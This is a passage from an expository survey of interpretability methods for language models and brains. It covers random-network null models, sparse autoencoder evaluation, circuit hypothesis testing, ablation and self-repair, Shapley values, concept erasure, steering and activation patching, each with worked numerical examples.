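Adding the 1s counts the real network as one of the draws, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any B. The smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. These minimums can be too large for a search over layers, a point the paper doesn't pursue. A Bonferroni correction over 12 layers requires p ≤ 0.0042, which needs at least 239 random networks. Comparing the real network's best layer with the best layer of each random network would take less compute.

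The paper's appendix applies the test to linear probes for three concepts, with 100 random networks each time:

| Concept | Null networks | Compared with guessing | Compared with the null networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT, all weights random | Every layer far better | No layer distinguishable, though the gap widens in later layers |
| Part of speech | BERT, all weights random | Every layer better | Only the middle layers better, and by much less |
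| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M, a small language model, with trained word vectors and random layers | Far better even from the word vectors alone | Final layers better |

For every layer of the trained BERT, at least 5 of the 100 random networks did as well or better on sentiment, so no layer's result was significant at the 5% level. This may be partly because the researchers averaged over all the words in a text, which favours whatever can be learned from the words regardless of their order.

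The geography result shows how effect sizes can mislead. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced that to about 38% by the final layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The paper gives the trained model's final advantage as about 25 standard deviations, but the random networks presumably all scored nearly the same, so even a small advantage would amount to many standard deviations.

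### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure, illustrated here with grammatical number:

| Failure | Example | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimation error | The best layer for number changes with the random seed or the sample of sentences | Repeated runs, error bars, corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | A researcher looks for a single direction, but even the best one predicts number poorly | Reporting how well the best explanation fits |
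| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible accounts of how the network handles number fit equally well | Reporting both, and finding an experiment that separates them |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read number at layer 6, and the paper says that layer 6 computes it | A null model suited to the claim |

The random BERT combines the first and last of the four problems. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of them, because collecting more of the same data doesn't help. It can arise from overdetermination, in which several pathways can each produce the behaviour alone. Some causal methods can also return explanations for random networks.

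To make such failures easier to spot, the paper suggests treating every explanation as a simplified model of the network. A study would declare which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations it allows, and how it scores errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. For a circuit, a question might be what the network outputs on a certain sentence when an experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. If several explanations have the same lowest L, the study should report all of them. The scheme can't stop researchers from choosing questions that favour the explanation they like, as the paper admits, but it does make the choice visible. The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing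 them.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of Pythia language models with autoencoders trained on several randomised versions of each model. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As a control, the study also fed trained models fresh random noise in place of each word vector, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

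They then sampled 100 directions from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation of each direction based on text that activated it. The model was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens had activated the direction. If it did this reliably, the direction got a high interpretability score.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers. The autoencoders also reconstructed activations broadly as well for random models as for trained ones. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found anything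 the model learned.

But the directions weren't the same. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where pᵢ is the share of the direction's total activity that falls on token i. A direction that responds only to "farmers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained models entropy rose with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way, so many of their directions probably just detected one or a few particular tokens. Those are easy to explain, which would account for the high scores. Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, though, because the noise control had high entropy throughout.

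Heap and colleagues tested one family of models on one text dataset, with one model writing the explanations, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike the meanings of words, don't have to occur sparsely in the input.

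### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

A null model can also come from the network being studied. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared published circuits with other parts of the same network. A circuit is a set of connections between components that supposedly carries out one task. To run a circuit alone, they replaced the signal on every other connection, usually with its value on a similar input that lacks the key information.

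One study tested four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, and two that researchers had compiled into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit was known for those two. Three strict tests checked whether each circuit performed as well as the full model, whether the performance of what remained after removing the circuit was unrelated to the full model's performance, and whether the circuit contained only connections it needed.

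| Circuit | Matches the model | Removal leaves nothing | No spare connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction: complete a sequence that appeared earlier | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring: name the next variable in a description of Python code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object: name the person who receives something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
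| Greater-than: give an end year later than the start year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The test for unnecessary connections shows how to build a null model without knowing which connections are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, assumed it was useless, and measured how much removing one of its connections changed the score. They repeated this thousands of times and compared the results with the effect of removing each original connection, using a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections. The greater-than circuit could lose about half its connections, and the indirect-object circuit about a fifth, with little effect on how closely they matched the model.

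The four discovered circuits were still far from arbitrary. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the full model better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. The results of removing circuits were harder to interpret because, for the same two tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This suggests that the replacement signals caused some of the damage.

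In the first two tests, a circuit passes if the data show no significant discrepancy. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real discrepancy, so a circuit may pass because there were too few examples to detect one.

### Choosing a null model

Each null model preserves some properties of the original system and destroys others, so each one answers a different question.

| Null model | Question about a finding | Limitation |
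| --- | --- | --- |
| All weights random | Does it depend on training at all? | Removes everything training did, so it can't show which part mattered |
| Trained word vectors, random layers | Does it depend on more than the word vectors? | Doesn't show which layer contributes |
| One block of layers reset | Does it depend on what those layers learned? | Later layers receive input unlike any they saw in training |
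| Shuffled labels | Could the method find as much for a meaningless label? | Doesn't detect information that comes straight from the input |
| Randomly rotated activations | Is it specific to single units? | Useless for a linear probe, which works equally well after a rotation |
| Early training checkpoints | When did it appear, and did the behaviour appear with it? | Two things can appear together without one causing the other |

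"Random weights" can mean several things. Heap and colleagues used Pythia's original starting weights in one version, and in others drew new weights with the same average and variance as the trained ones. By several measures, the models with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely, perhaps because they kept the overall size of its weights. This resemblance makes them the stricter comparison.

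Network neuroscientists, who study the brain as a graph of connected regions, have used null models, or randomized networks for comparison, for about two decades. A common one rewires the connections at random while keeping each region's number of connections the same. If the real brain has more tightly connected clusters than the rewired one, the number of connections per region can't be the reason. *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 proposal, argues that interpretability researchers should adopt such tools now that they also describe models as graphs. It specifies the conditions a transformer graph would have to meet first, and lists eight ideas to test, with criteria for failure. It reports no experiments on transformers, so how well the approach works on them is still unknown.

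In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) estimates that circular reasoning, which presents existing knowledge as new discovery, affected more than three thousand studies in the field over a decade. He recommends building existing knowledge into a benchmark null model and testing each proposed discovery against it. For a language model, this favours null models that keep the trained word vectors, since we already know that word vectors carry information about words.

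### Random networks carry real information

The dead salmon's brain carried no information about the photographs, so anything the scan found was noise. A random network differs in this respect, because texts with different words nearly always produce different activations. A probe that predicts sentiment from a random BERT has therefore found a real pattern, probably that reviews containing words like "awful" tend to be negative.

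Heap and colleagues raise a similar point about autoencoders. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions out of many, x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

A random network can preserve sparse structure in its inputs. It changes the directions, but the same few are active for each input. An autoencoder that recovers the new directions therefore describes the network's activations correctly. Random layers may also create some sparse structure. In a small experiment, a random network's outputs were almost as easy to describe sparsely when its inputs were noise as when they were sparse. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

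Whether such a result is a false discovery depends on the claim. Sentiment can be decodable from layer 6 of both a trained BERT and a random one, but to claim that BERT learned to represent sentiment there, one must show that it is more decodable from the trained network. The revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this distinction for parts of speech, saying that layers that failed the test may well contain the information and that the quantity of interest is how much the trained model adds.

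A trained model may use information even if a probe decodes it equally well from a random network. For example, a probe at the subject's position can tell "farmer" from "farmers" in a random network, but the trained model may still use that difference to choose the verb form.

When testing what a network has learned, it helps to choose a concept that can't be identified from the words alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such a task as a contrast but doesn't test one. Subject number would work with suitable sentences. For example, "The farmer near the clerks" has a singular subject and "The clerks near the farmer" has a plural one, but they contain the same words, so the averages of their word vectors are identical. Transformers with random weights also receive some information about word order, so the trained model still needs to be compared with them. If it clearly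 outperforms them, it has learned something about subjects, or at least about which noun comes first.

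## Removing a component or a concept

The rest of a trained network may not use its representation of a concept, even if it represents the concept better than a random network does. A researcher can check by removing the representation and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes. Neurologists have reasoned this way since at least 1861, when Paul Broca linked a patient's loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. A lesion can show that a behaviour depends on a region under the conditions tested, but by itself it can't show what the region does. If a lesion changes nothing, the region may still have been contributing to the behaviour.

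### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Unlike a surgeon removing tissue, a researcher who ablates a unit has to replace its activation with another value, because the next layer still takes input from that position. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its activation on another, randomly chosen input.

Suppose a unit's activation is 5 for singular subjects and 7 for plural ones, and later layers treat lower values as more singular.

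| Ablation | Singular subject | Plural subject | What later layers receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 7 | The correct number |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | A very strong singular signal for both |
| Mean | 6 | 6 | No signal either way |
| Resample | 5 or 7 | 5 or 7 | A signal unrelated to the sentence |

Zero ablation would leave agreement intact for singular subjects and ruin it for plural ones, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the unit matters only for plurals. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe every ablation as a dose of the original signal:

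λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the unit's activations on two matched sentences, v is the replacement value, and Δ is the activation on the other sentence minus the activation on the sentence being changed. A dose of 1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 removes the difference between the sentences, and −1 swaps in the other sentence's activation. In the example, zero ablation gives the singular sentence a dose of 2(6 − 0)/2 = 6 and the plural one a dose of −6. Mean ablation gives both a dose of 0, but it doesn't do so for every pair. For a pair with activations of 5.5 and 5.7, setting both to 6 makes both look more plural than the plural sentence originally did.

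The methods also measure different things. Later layers may rely on this unit being around 6 for every sentence. Zero ablation removes that constant along with the information about number. Mean and resample ablation keep the usual level and remove only what varies with the input, which is normally what a researcher looking for a concept wants to measure. Resampling also keeps each replaced activation within its natural range, though it is noisy and needs many draws.

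A transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size before it computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that removing a component usually shortens this vector, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. They call the amount that a component's own output adds to the right token's logit its direct effect. If the rescaling amplifies the rest by a factor r, then

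change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

If the logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the rescaling factor r is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. This drop is smaller than 0.5, so the head seems to matter less than it did, even though no other component has changed its output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, r was above 1 for 90.66% of tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling fixed.

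### Dissociations

Suppose that ablating component X harms subject-verb agreement but hardly affects the closing of brackets. This is a single dissociation. It's weak evidence that X specialises in agreement, since agreement may simply be the harder task and any damage might harm it first. A double dissociation adds a second component with the opposite effect. These made-up numbers show the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

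| Component ablated | Agreement | Closing brackets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 35 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 37 |

Difficulty alone can't explain both rows. The language-selective units described earlier failed even the weaker test, because removing them damaged every ability the researchers measured.

A double dissociation doesn't establish that the brain has a separate module for each task, though neuropsychologists have often taken it as evidence of this. Suppose units a and b each have an activation of 1, and a model handles agreement when 3a + b is at least 2 and brackets when a + 3b is at least 2. Ablating a leaves 1 for agreement, which fails, and 3 for brackets, which passes. Ablating b does the reverse. Each ablation breaks only one task, even though both units contribute to both, because losing a unit's smaller contribution still leaves the total above the threshold.

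David Plaut (1995) found a less contrived case in a neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Depending on where he damaged it, the network lost more abstract words than concrete ones or the reverse, although it had no separate component for either. Malcolm Young, Claus Hilgetag and Jack Scannell (2000) simulated lesions in a model of the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Damaging one area lowered activity in other, intact areas. With every conventional way of inferring function from lesions, including double dissociation, it was easy to attribute a function to the wrong structure.

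A double dissociation is still useful, because it shows that X and Y aren't interchangeable. To infer separate modules from it, a researcher has to assume something about how the parts interact.

### Off-target effects and recovery in brains

Young and colleagues also modelled an interaction between two lesions. A cat that has lost the visual cortex on one side ignores objects on the opposite side. In 1966 James Sprague reported that a second lesion, to the superior colliculus in the midbrain on the undamaged side, restored the cat's ability to orient towards them. The cat therefore still had the machinery for orienting after the first lesion, but something suppressed it. Anyone who saw only the first lesion would have overestimated the visual cortex's role in orienting.

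Timothy Otchy and colleagues (2015) found the difference between silencing and lesions in rats as well as in the zebra finches described earlier. Silencing the rats' motor cortex severely disrupted a learned movement pattern, but after a permanent lesion the skill returned without treatment. In the birds, they had silenced a region called Nif, and they traced the difference to HVC, a song-control region that receives input from Nif. Suddenly losing this input disrupted HVC's own activity. Over the days after a Nif lesion, HVC's activity and the song both returned to normal, probably because neurons adjust to keep their activity in a working range. Silencing therefore made Nif look essential to a song that the bird could produce without it.

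Ablating part of a network is closer to suddenly silencing a brain region than to studying an old lesion, because the remaining weights do not adapt before later layers process the altered activations. Fine-tuning the network after the ablation roughly corresponds to recovery, but restored performance could mean either that the component was dispensable or that the network had learned a new way to do the task.

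Other compensation is much faster. Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) found that in the mice that had to wait before moving, one hemisphere of the premotor cortex could restore activity in the other before the wait was over. The recovery favoured the activity that determined the coming movement. When the researchers cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, each hemisphere could maintain the plan alone.

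### Self-repair in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts to complete with a fact, such as the sport a named person plays, and resample-ablated one layer's attention step at a time. They compared the direct effect of every later step before and after each ablation.

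Ablating a layer usually did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone, even though ablation also deprives later layers of input. In one example, ablating attention at layer 18 caused attention at layer 20 to contribute more. Late feed-forward steps, which had been lowering the logit of the model's favoured token, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response to losing it. An earlier study had suggested that networks learn backups because of dropout, which switches off random units during training. That can't explain the backups here, because this model was trained without dropout.

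Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair after ablating single attention heads, using ordinary text and several model families. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the logit rose above its original value. Rescaling alone offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough indication, and they also describe it as up to 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

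Some of the rest came from small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Many such neurons had been cancelling part of the head's effect and stopped when the head was ablated. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This looks like 70% repair, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

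Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is how self-repair works in general. They asked four language models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They then changed those neurons' signal in steps and measured the contribution E of other directions further on. Most followed a straight line

E(λ) = own + γλ

where γ is the slope and "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the dose. With own = −0.5 and γ = −1, a direction contributes −1.5 in the intact model, −0.5 when the signal is neutral, and +0.5 when it is reversed. A single ablation would record only that the contribution rose by 1. A true backup switch would stay flat and then jump, and a researcher needs several doses to tell the two apart. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted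 at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might fit them equally well. The experiments also cover only true-or-false answers at one position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because they promote or suppress truth-related words. In their audit, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate might suggest. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism, and results from one task don't refute that.

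Opposition between components is common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to each token's vector. In five of seven model families, the contributions pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The cosine between two unrelated random vectors of 4,096 numbers would typically be within 0.016 of zero. The pattern was absent 5% of the way through one model's training and visible by 21%. A layer also corrected more when the layer before it contributed more, so ablating the earlier layer should weaken the correction and make the damage look smaller. But GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain every case of self-repair.

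### When either of two units is enough

In the simplest case of overdetermination, either of two units is enough for the model to choose the right verb, so removing one changes nothing, while removing both stops the verb from agreeing with its subject. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions rather than a preference for simpler explanations, which would probably leave out one of the two units.

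Some redundant components are backups that contribute little until the main component fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should favour "Mary" over "John". Three "name-mover" heads produce much of this preference, yet removing them lowered the gap between the two names' logits only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

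They search for backups by scoring each remaining head on how much its importance grows:

score = size of its effect with the main heads removed − size of its effect with them present

This method ranked the eight known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, while the best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an average of only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the model is damaged. Gong and colleagues also removed the name-movers while holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs, which removed a further 0.90 of the gap.

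The researcher has to know the main components before using this method. The score also predicted repair less well outside the known circuit. Over twelve tests on other sets of heads, its rank correlation with how much each head actually repaired averaged only 0.12. The eight backup heads together already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, rising to 1.68 after the removal, although Gong and colleagues call them dormant. Their contribution before the removal fits Ahmad and colleagues' view that the capacity to compensate is partly active all along. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit followed their straight-line law, all with negative slopes.

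### Sharing credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Alon Keinan and colleagues (2004) used it to divide a behaviour among the parts of a network. Start with every unit ablated, restore them one at a time in some order, and record how much performance improves at each step. A unit's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

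φᵢ = average of [v(units restored before i, plus i) − v(units restored before i)]

where v is performance with only the listed units working. If either of two units is enough, the first one restored raises performance from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each has a value of ½. The values always add up to the difference between the intact network and the fully ablated one.

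A value of ½ is much more informative than the 0 from single ablations, but it doesn't reveal the redundancy. Compare a network that needs both units:

| Units working | Either is enough | Both are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

The two networks have the same Shapley values but different interactions. The interaction, v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), is −1 when either unit is enough and +1 when both are needed. The table is the same whether two units work side by side or one is a backup that stays inactive while the other works, so Shapley analysis would give half the credit to a unit that did nothing in the intact network. That makes sense for asking what the units could do, but not for asking what produced the verb in a particular sentence.

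The exact calculation requires performance for every subset of units, which is infeasible even for BERT's 144 attention heads, so researchers instead sample random orders. A thousand orders for 144 heads require about 144,000 evaluations, each on a whole set of test sentences. For a unit whose improvement is 0 in half the orders and 1 in the rest, the standard error of its average improvement is 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016. The larger problem is that most of these evaluations involve a heavily damaged network. A language model with half its heads missing may produce nonsense, so the effect of restoring one more head is weak evidence of what that head does in normal operation.

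Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag (2022) tried the method on a small artificial network that played a classic arcade game. They lesioned its nodes and connections one at a time, then in combinations. Single lesions gave a biased picture of what each part contributed and missed important details that multi-site lesions captured. If single lesions fail in such a small network, they are unlikely to be reliable in a brain. The experiment is weaker evidence that Shapley values are correct, because nobody had an independent account of each node's contribution to compare them with.

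Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou (2020) used sampling to estimate Shapley values for the filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values was enough to destroy its accuracy.

### Erasing a concept

Ablating a component removes everything it does. A better test of whether a model uses grammatical number would remove only the information about number. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) called their version of this test amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until probes did no better than guessing. They then ran the rest of BERT on the edited activations and measured how well it still predicted words.

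This method can remove many directions, and a model that loses 300 of its 768 directions will get worse whatever they contained. The essential control is therefore to remove the same number of random directions. Removing part-of-speech information harmed BERT's predictions much more than the control did. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although probes could decode it well. As a further check, Elazar's team gave the model the erased labels separately and tested whether its predictions recovered.

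Removing random directions is a fairly lenient control. Removing 300 of 768 random directions removes 39% of the variance in the activations on average, but removing a probe's directions may remove more. A stricter control would match the amount of variance removed as well as the number of directions.

The repeated procedure can also destroy information unrelated to the concept. In the earlier example, the two channels are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is whether a person sees a face and d is the heartbeat. The best probe for s has weights (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves both channels equal to d + s/2, so a second probe can still predict s better than chance. Removing the second probe's direction sets both channels to zero, which erases the heartbeat along with s.

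Nora Belrose and colleagues (2023) found a way to avoid this, called LEACE. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than ignoring the activations exactly when every value of the concept has the same mean activation. LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values,

x′ = x − p × [w · (x − μ)] / (w · p)

where w is the best linear probe, μ is the overall mean and p is the mean difference between the two values. In other words, it reads the concept with the probe's weights and subtracts it along the pattern. In the example, w = (1, −1) and p is proportional to (1, 0), so x₁ − x₂ comes off the first channel and both channels become d. The face is gone and the heartbeat is intact.

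LEACE doesn't remove information that can only be read nonlinearly. The hypothetical unit C from the section on mixed selectivity had the same average activation for singular and plural subjects, so LEACE would leave it unchanged. A later layer could still determine whether the subject was singular or plural by combining C's activation with information about whether the sentence was a question. Transformers have many nonlinear steps, so a model might still use a concept after linear erasure.

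### Damage to correlated concepts

LEACE leaves the heartbeat intact only if it is uncorrelated with the face. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, the same formula turns both channels into d − s/2, which has only 75% of the heartbeat's original variance. Linear erasure has to remove the other 25% because it predicts the face. If the model then makes mistakes, a researcher can't tell whether they come from losing the concept or from losing something correlated with it.

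Guerner and colleagues give the extreme example of a text where "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural, so the verb's identity still reveals number after number is erased. Removing all information about number would require deleting the verb as well, which would erase the whole two-dimensional activation. They therefore evaluate an erasure after recombining the number part of one activation with the remaining part of another, which makes the two parts independent. The recombination produces combinations that the text never contained, such as "walks".

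A good subspace for grammatical number must meet four criteria. It contains all the information about number, it contains nothing else, removing it leaves no information about number in the rest of the representation, and removing it preserves all other information. By these criteria, the single direction that LEACE found for English verbs held a large share of the information about number, and removing it left other information relatively undisturbed.

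An older approach requires the researcher to name the correlated concepts. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether a sentiment classifier reacts to the adjectives in a political article or to the politicians it mentions. They trained a second copy of BERT to forget one concept while continuing to predict chosen "control" concepts, then compared the classifier's output when it used each copy. Three of their four datasets included pairs of texts that differed in the concept under study, so they could check the estimated effect against the true one. The method protects only the control concepts the researcher names. It also changes the weights of the second copy, so the comparison shows how much the classifier's output depends on the concept but not where the original network represents it.

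If erasing a concept doesn't change a model's behavior, the result is as hard to interpret as an ablation that has no effect. In BERT's middle layers, the subject's grammatical number is spread over several positions in the sentence. Erasing it only at "farmer" could leave subject-verb agreement unchanged because attention can still copy it from another word. A researcher would have to erase it at every position, and perhaps over several layers, before concluding that BERT doesn't use it.

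## Stimulating and swapping activity

Erasing a concept removes information from a network, but many other kinds of damage can also make it choose the wrong verb. Supplying false information is a more specific test. If a researcher changes an activation so that the model should treat "farmer" as plural, and the model switches from "knows" to "know" without making other errors, general damage is an unlikely explanation. Neuroscientists do something similar when they stimulate neurons with a small electric current.

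### Stimulating face-selective cortex

Some neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, respond more to faces than to other objects. *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization* (Afraz, Kiani and Esteky, 2006) tested whether activating these neurons changes what a monkey reports seeing. Two macaques saw noisy pictures for 54 ms each, then looked at one of two targets to answer "face" or "not a face". On random trials, the researchers passed a 50-microampere current through an electrode for 50 ms. They stimulated 31 face-selective sites and 55 other sites in the same area.

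Stimulation significantly shifted the answers towards "face" at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites and at only one of the others. It never shifted them significantly the other way. To measure the size of the shift, the researchers fitted the curve

P("face") = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + λ))

where x is the strength of the picture, positive for faces and negative for other objects, and λ applies only on stimulated trials. The ratio λ/b is then the amount of extra face in the picture that would have had the same effect as the current. This shift was larger at more selective sites, with a correlation of 0.64 when the current came 50 to 100 ms after the picture appeared. When it came in the first 50 ms, before visual signals normally reach this area, the correlation was 0.15 and not significant.

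The "face" target was always on the left, but it seems unlikely that the current simply drew the monkeys' eyes leftwards, because the effective sites were split almost evenly between one monkey's left hemisphere and the other's right, and the effect grew with selectivity. Whether the monkeys saw a face or only felt inclined to answer "face" is less clear. At least some of the effect is probably on perception, because when Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2012) stimulated face-selective cortex in a human patient, he reported that the faces of people in front of him changed.

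Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, tested whether stimulating face patches, which are small face-selective regions, affects only the perception of faces. Monkeys judged whether two pictures in a row showed the same thing. Stimulating a patch strongly distorted their perception of faces if the electrode was near the patch's centre. It had no effect on how they perceived many other objects, but it did affect how they perceived apples and cartoon houses, which are shaped somewhat like faces, and some objects that didn't activate the patch at all.

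The patch wasn't responding to those objects without the current, so the experiment shows an influence that the patch can have on them, but not one that it normally has. Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, found a related problem with patches that respond to bodies, where the category a patch responds to most didn't by itself explain how stimulating the patch changed behaviour.

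### Steering and its controls

Steering adds a vector v to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv

If v is the mean difference in activation between plural and singular subjects, then α = 1 moves the average singular activation to the average plural one, which gives the dose a natural scale. Larger doses are common. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

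Testing only one dose can be misleading, as it can in ablation. Suppose the model's score for "know" minus its score for "knows" is −3 for singular subjects and +3 for plural ones. If the model uses v to tell singular from plural, this difference should rise steadily as α goes from 0 to 1 in a singular sentence, and subtracting v from a plural sentence should produce "knows". If the difference stays flat until α = 8 and then jumps, the model may be reacting to an extreme activation rather than to a plural subject.

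The usual control is to add random vectors of the same length, which tests whether any disturbance of that size would change the verb. This control is weak in a large model, because a random vector barely moves the activation along any direction the model is sensitive to. A stronger control is to add the mean difference for another concept, such as present versus past tense, rescaled to the same length. Afraz and colleagues used this kind of control when they applied the same current to non-selective sites in similar tissue.

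The side effects to look for depend on the claim. A vector for the subject's number shouldn't change the form of the verb that follows "The farmers want to", where English requires "know" rather than "knows" whatever the subject. If steering towards singular makes the model continue with "knows", the vector probably promotes verbs ending in "s" instead of changing what the model represents about the subject. Researchers also need to check that the model still performs unrelated tasks normally.

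The average effect of steering can hide failures. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Daniel Tan and colleagues (2024) in which directions that probes could read accurately did not steer reliably. Effects varied widely between inputs, and some inputs moved in the wrong direction. It helps to report the share of sentences that responded as predicted as well as the average shift. Even then, several different vectors can produce the same shift.

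### Patching one sentence into another

Activation patching takes the new value from a real input, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a vector or a dose. Take a model that reads from left to right and these two openings:

- Base: The farmer near the clerks
- Source: The farmers near the clerks

The researcher first runs the source and stores its activations. She then runs the base, replaces the activation at one layer and position with the stored one, and lets the later layers continue. With S for the score of "know" minus "knows",

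effect = (S after patching − S for the base) / (S for the source − S for the base)

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that the model now behaves as it does on the source. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| Activation replaced | Score | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −3.0 | 0 |
| Subject, layer 1 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Subject, layer 10 | −2.9 | 0.02 |
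| "clerks", layer 1 | −3.0 | 0 |
| "clerks", layer 10 | 2.8 | 0.97 |

The high values would appear in almost any model that gets agreement right. The subject's number has to enter at the subject, and it has to reach "clerks" by the last layers because the model predicts the verb from there. Neither value shows that the model computes number at that position. The change between them is informative because it narrows down the layers where attention copies the number from the subject to "clerks". The researcher can then patch the attention heads in those layers one at a time.

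The choice of measure also affects the result. If patching one head raises the score from −3 to −1, the effect is 0.33 by the formula above. The effect is 0.24 if we measure the probability of "know" when the model has to choose between the two verbs, and 0 if we measure which verb the model prefers, because it still prefers "knows". Hu and colleagues point out that the way researchers corrupt the input matters too. Adding random noise to the subject's word vector removes the information, but it also gives the model a vector that no sentence would produce.

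### Restoring and disrupting

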